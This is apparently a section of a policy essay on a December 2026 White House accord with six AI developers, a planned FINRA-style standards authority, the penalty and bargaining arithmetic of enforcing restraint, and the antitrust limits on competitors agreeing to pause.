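On 3 December officials met the six companies again and set dates, which CNA reports from a White House statement.

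| Date | What the companies are to do | How firmly they promised |
|---|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor | "Agreed" |
| **31 December 2026** | Announce a process for putting the technical controls in place | "Agreed" |
| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed" |
| **31 January 2027** | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

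Dates make the accord easier to check. Anyone can see in January whether a company has named an auditor, so a company that hasn't will face awkward questions. It is much harder to tell whether the auditor does good work. The phrase "minimum internal standards" also leaves unclear whether all six companies must meet the same minimum or each may write its own.

### A regulator that the companies would run

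The planned standards body grew out of Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for testing frontier models before release. The Straits Times reports that he thought the industry should provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate engineers and a great deal of computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then began working on the idea together.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a tentative plan for an authority that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Nobody has set out how the new authority would enforce its standards.

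The three companies had first wanted federal oversight but dropped it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch had become public by early December, so the authority was apparently still only planned, but it was not yet behind schedule.

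Without federal oversight, the AI authority would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. American law also requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so an expelled firm has to stop that trading. A company expelled from the AI authority could keep training and selling models.

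### How large a penalty has to be

In the payoff table, cheating on a restrained rival raises a company's payoff from 3 to 4. Let *p* be the chance that an outside body detects the breach and *F* the penalty it then imposes. A cheat can expect 4 − *pF*, which is no better than 3 when

*p* × *F* ≥ 1.

| Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that deters | What a cheat has left if caught |
|---|---|---|
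| 100% | 1 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 25% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | −6 |

At a 25 per cent chance of detection, the penalty has to reduce a cheating company's payoff to 0, the same as that of the rival it exploited. At 10 per cent, the penalty has to be two and a half times the payoff from cheating, and the company may be unable to pay it. An outside body with modest penalties therefore has to be very good at detecting cheating.

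Fines the size of FINRA's would be far too small to deter an AI developer from racing. In 2021 FINRA ordered the brokerage firm Robinhood to pay about $70 million, the largest penalty it had ever imposed. Suppose that racing while others hold back is worth an extra $10 billion to a developer, which may be modest for a company as large as Anthropic. A $70 million fine would not deter that developer even if it were certain to be caught. If the chance of detection were 25 per cent, the fine would have to be at least $40 billion.

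| Who enforces | What it could do to a cheat | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| **The White House, under the accord** | Criticise it in public; withhold favours and contracts | The accord sets no penalty |
| **Federal Trade Commission (FTC)** | Treat a broken public promise as deception | Large fines usually require a breach of an earlier order |
| **Courts** | Award damages to people harmed | Somebody has to be harmed first, and prove the cause |
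| **The planned authority** | Withdraw certification; expel it; fine it, if members sign a contract allowing this | Members can leave |
| **A regulator of the kind Amodei proposes** | Block a model's release | Congress has not created it |

The middle rows matter because a voluntary promise can have legal effects that its text doesn't mention. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive. A first case normally ends in an order about the company's future conduct, and breaking that order can lead to a large penalty, such as the $5 billion Facebook agreed to pay in 2019. Baker Botts reports that the FTC is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and that a White House task force is studying how existing liability law applies to them. A promise to hire an auditor by a certain date is specific enough for a deception case, but a promise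 that a committee "will aim to" meet probably isn't.

The accord could also affect private lawsuits, as Schildkraut (2026) suggests in *White House AI Accord Could Reshape Reasonable Care*. Courts in negligence cases ask whether the defendant took reasonable care, and an industry's own standards can be evidence of what that requires. A hacking victim could point out that the developer had no working internal team, but the developer could also cite its four layers to show that it had been careful. Companies therefore have a reason to keep the standards easy to meet.

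Detection depends on who picks the auditor. "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For one group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Under the accord, each company apparently hires its own auditor. The planned authority could do better if it assigned auditors as well as certifying them, though its founders haven't said it would.

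### Punishing a member that the others need

A penalty also won't deter a company that expects the others not to impose it. In the five-developer version of the payoff table, each company gets 3 when all five hold back. If one breaks away and races, it gets 4 and the other four still get 2.25 each. They could punish it by racing too, but then everyone would get 1, so each of the four would lose 1.25. They might accept that loss to deter future cheats, but the company that broke away could reasonably bet that they wouldn't.

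An agreement among only three of the five, such as the founders of the planned authority, would work differently. Each member gets 1.50 while the agreement lasts. If one breaks away, the remaining two would get 0.75 each by staying in and 1 each by racing, so they would race too. Their threat to race is therefore credible, but carrying it out would end the agreement.

Punishing one member without ending the agreement requires a penalty aimed at that member alone, such as a fine. The companies' business ties make this difficult. Google owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with chips, so a heavy fine on Anthropic would also hurt Google, another of the three founders. Nvidia sells chips to most of the accord's signatories. If the authority got a third of its budget from each founder, its staff would also know that fining one of them might cost the authority a third of its income. By contrast,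 FINRA has about 3,000 member firms and can expel almost any of them with little effect on its budget.

A government has its own reasons to go easy on a leading company. The Trump administration wants American developers to stay ahead of China, and it would weaken that effort by blocking the best American model. A regulator with a fixed schedule of penalties, or an authority that had to pay out a member's deposit after a breach, would have less room to make exceptions.

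Some private bodies have punished important members. American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO rated plants and used the ratings to shame chief executives in front of their peers. In 1987 regulators shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had slept on duty. INPO then criticised the owner's management so severely that it helped to force out the company's leaders. The utilities accepted this because another accident anywhere could have closed all their plants, and because INPO was backed by a government regulator with the power to close them. AI companies may come to fear one another's accidents in the same way, but so far they have no such regulator.

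### Why a weak deal can come quickly

The accord came 17 days after Amodei's September essay, but binding limits made little progress in the following two months. The political scientist James Fearon offers a possible explanation in "Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation" (1998). He argues that states first bargain over which deal to make and then have to enforce it. The longer they expect to deal with each other, the easier a deal is to enforce, because a state that cheats has more to lose. But the deal is also harder to reach, because both sides will live with the terms for longer and so have more reason to hold out for better ones.

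Suppose, as a simplified version of the payoff table, that only two deals are available. One gives A 3.5 a month and B 2.5, and the other gives A 2.5 and B 3.5. Until one side accepts the deal it likes less, they race and get 1 a month each. Let *r* be their monthly discount rate. A side that holds out for another month gives up 1.5. If its rival concedes, it gains an extra 1 a month from then on, which is worth 1/*r* today. In equilibrium, each side is indifferent between waiting and conceding, which requires its rival to concede at a rate of 1.5*r* a month. Either side may concede, so they reach a deal after 1/(3*r*) months on average.

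The side with the worse deal is more tempted to cheat later. Cheating would give it 4 a month instead of 2.5 until its rival noticed, and 1 a month afterwards. The gain and the loss are both 1.5 a month, so it gains nothing overall by cheating if the time after discovery counts for at least as much as the time before, which is the case when the rival notices within 0.69/*r* months.

| Discount rate per month | Average time to reach a deal | Longest detection lag at which the deal holds |
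|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 months | 3.5 months |
| 10% | 3.3 months | 6.9 months |
| 2% | 16.7 months | 34.7 months |

If the sides are patient enough to make the deal ten times as robust, they also take ten times as long to reach it. As in the standoff between developers that pretend to be stubborn, the delay wipes out everything the sides could have gained by winning the better terms.

The accord fits the theory in one respect. A company can drop it at any time and could probably accept almost any wording, so no signatory had much reason to hold out for better terms. Terms in a federal law might bind for decades, so companies would have good reason to fight over who sets the capability thresholds or whether the wait before using a new model is 60 days or 90.

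For binding terms, though, the theory predicts that companies will refuse each other's proposals, and none has publicly done so. Fearon's argument suggests one possible reason: parties that doubt a deal could be enforced have little incentive to bargain hard over it, so they may never start. The companies' time horizon may also be too short for the long delays the theory predicts. If Amodei is right that models could reach critical abilities within a few years, developers should discount the future heavily, and deals should be quick to make, as the accord was, and hard to keep.

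Other explanations don't assume that anyone was holding out. The accord contained little that the leading developers weren't already doing or planning, so they gave up almost nothing by signing it. There are also political obstacles to binding terms. The president prefers what he calls "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts, and disagreements inside his administration stopped the executive order on the standards authority.

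The November elections may give the companies and politicians a reason to wait. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports new Democratic majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres had mattered a lot to more than half of voters. But incoming committee chairs were already resisting a special panel on AI that might take some of their work, and the majorities are well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. A company that expected the new Congress to pass a mild law might prefer to wait for it, while one that feared a strict law would have signed the accord to show that no law was needed.

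Events in 2027 could help distinguish between these explanations. If the companies start rejecting particular terms in a bill that could pass, Fearon's account gains support. If they agree quickly once antitrust officials say what they may discuss, the main obstacle was probably legal.

### What competitors may lawfully agree

In September, Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between competitors. OpenAI saw no need for one. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Amodei and Lehane may have had different talks in mind, since a conversation about security flaws carries much less legal risk than one about when to release the next model.

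The request met with suspicion in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". This was his personal opinion, but his agency is investigating the companies. Some requests seem to have gone well beyond a narrow waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes an attempt to write one into law.

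The main legal obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal *per se*, so the court won't consider any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause takes the form of an agreement not to produce something. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains how the legal risk depends on the pause's design. The table combines his analysis with guidance from the antitrust agencies.

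| What the companies do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Share technical warnings about cyber threats | Low; the agencies issued reassurance in 2014 |
| Pause separately, each by its own decision | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each sign a contract with the same auditor, which can order pauses | Uncertain; one company's failed test would still hold back another's product |
| Sign an agreement to pause together | High; a court may find it illegal *per se* |
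| Pause because a statute requires it | Largely none |

Courts may not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall mainly on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the proven harm.

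The measures that make a pause enforceable are also evidence against the companies. To raise *p* and *F* in the penalty condition, the companies need inspections, notices to one another and agreed consequences for cheating. Felstead points out that these establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Restraint without a contract is legally safer, because competitors that merely watch each other and act alike do not break the Sherman Act by that alone. But a public offer to slow down "if you do", followed by an acceptance, looks much more like an agreement. According to Stan, the consumers who sued in September cite both Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

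Punishing a member can be unlawful too. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their telephone lines to a dealer outside the exchange, without giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court held that this violated antitrust law because nothing in the exchange's duties under securities law justified denying him a hearing. FINRA's penalties are better protected because a federal agency supervises them. The AI authority would have no such protection if it told its members to stop dealing with a company it had expelled, so giving up federal oversight weakened it legally as well as practically.

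Most of the antitrust specialists who have commented oppose an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now oversees the division, has offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. The article adds that the 2014 guidance covers technical warnings but does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, both of which a pacing deal would cover.

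For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of unnamed antitrust experts about an antitrust exemption. Most rejected the idea but would welcome official guidance, such as a letter from the Justice Department saying whether it would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A letter would give only limited protection, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely one in the near term.

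OpenAI therefore seems to be right that no waiver is necessary for talks about tests and security flaws. Amodei's caution about a joint limit on speed is justified, but the narrow waiver he asked for would cover the talks and might not cover a resulting deal.

### Whether the industry should police itself

Critics of the planned authority object to who would run it. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these laboratories, which is a reason to discount his charge a little. But it has accepted common rules elsewhere. BetaKit reports that it signed the Paris call in November, although it is unclear how anyone would enforce that pledge either. Hanley and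 Rao (2026) go further than Gomez in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that self-regulation without penalties can fail. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies in "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000) and found that members were, if anything, cutting their pollution more slowly. The industry had no outside inspections at the time and expelled nobody for breaking the code. King and Lenox suggest that the code attracted companies that wanted a good reputation without doing the work.

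The companies can point out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first sought federal oversight for their authority, and that Amodei and Altman have both called for public rules. Microsoft did not sign the accord, but Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, also sees "no path forward without regulation". If the federal government won't act, a private authority could at least develop tests and train auditors that a later regulator could take over. Hassabis's point about money is also fair, since few public bodies could hire enough specialists or pay for testing on the scale he has in mind.

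Both sides therefore want public rules, and they disagree largely about what to do until those rules exist. The authority's charter will show how seriously its founders take the criticism. Smaller companies would have less to fear if they could vote on the standards and if the heaviest tests applied only to the most capable models, which mostly belong to the founders. Letting the staff publish adverse findings without the founders' consent would be a concession by the founders and would help answer the charge that they are protecting themselves.
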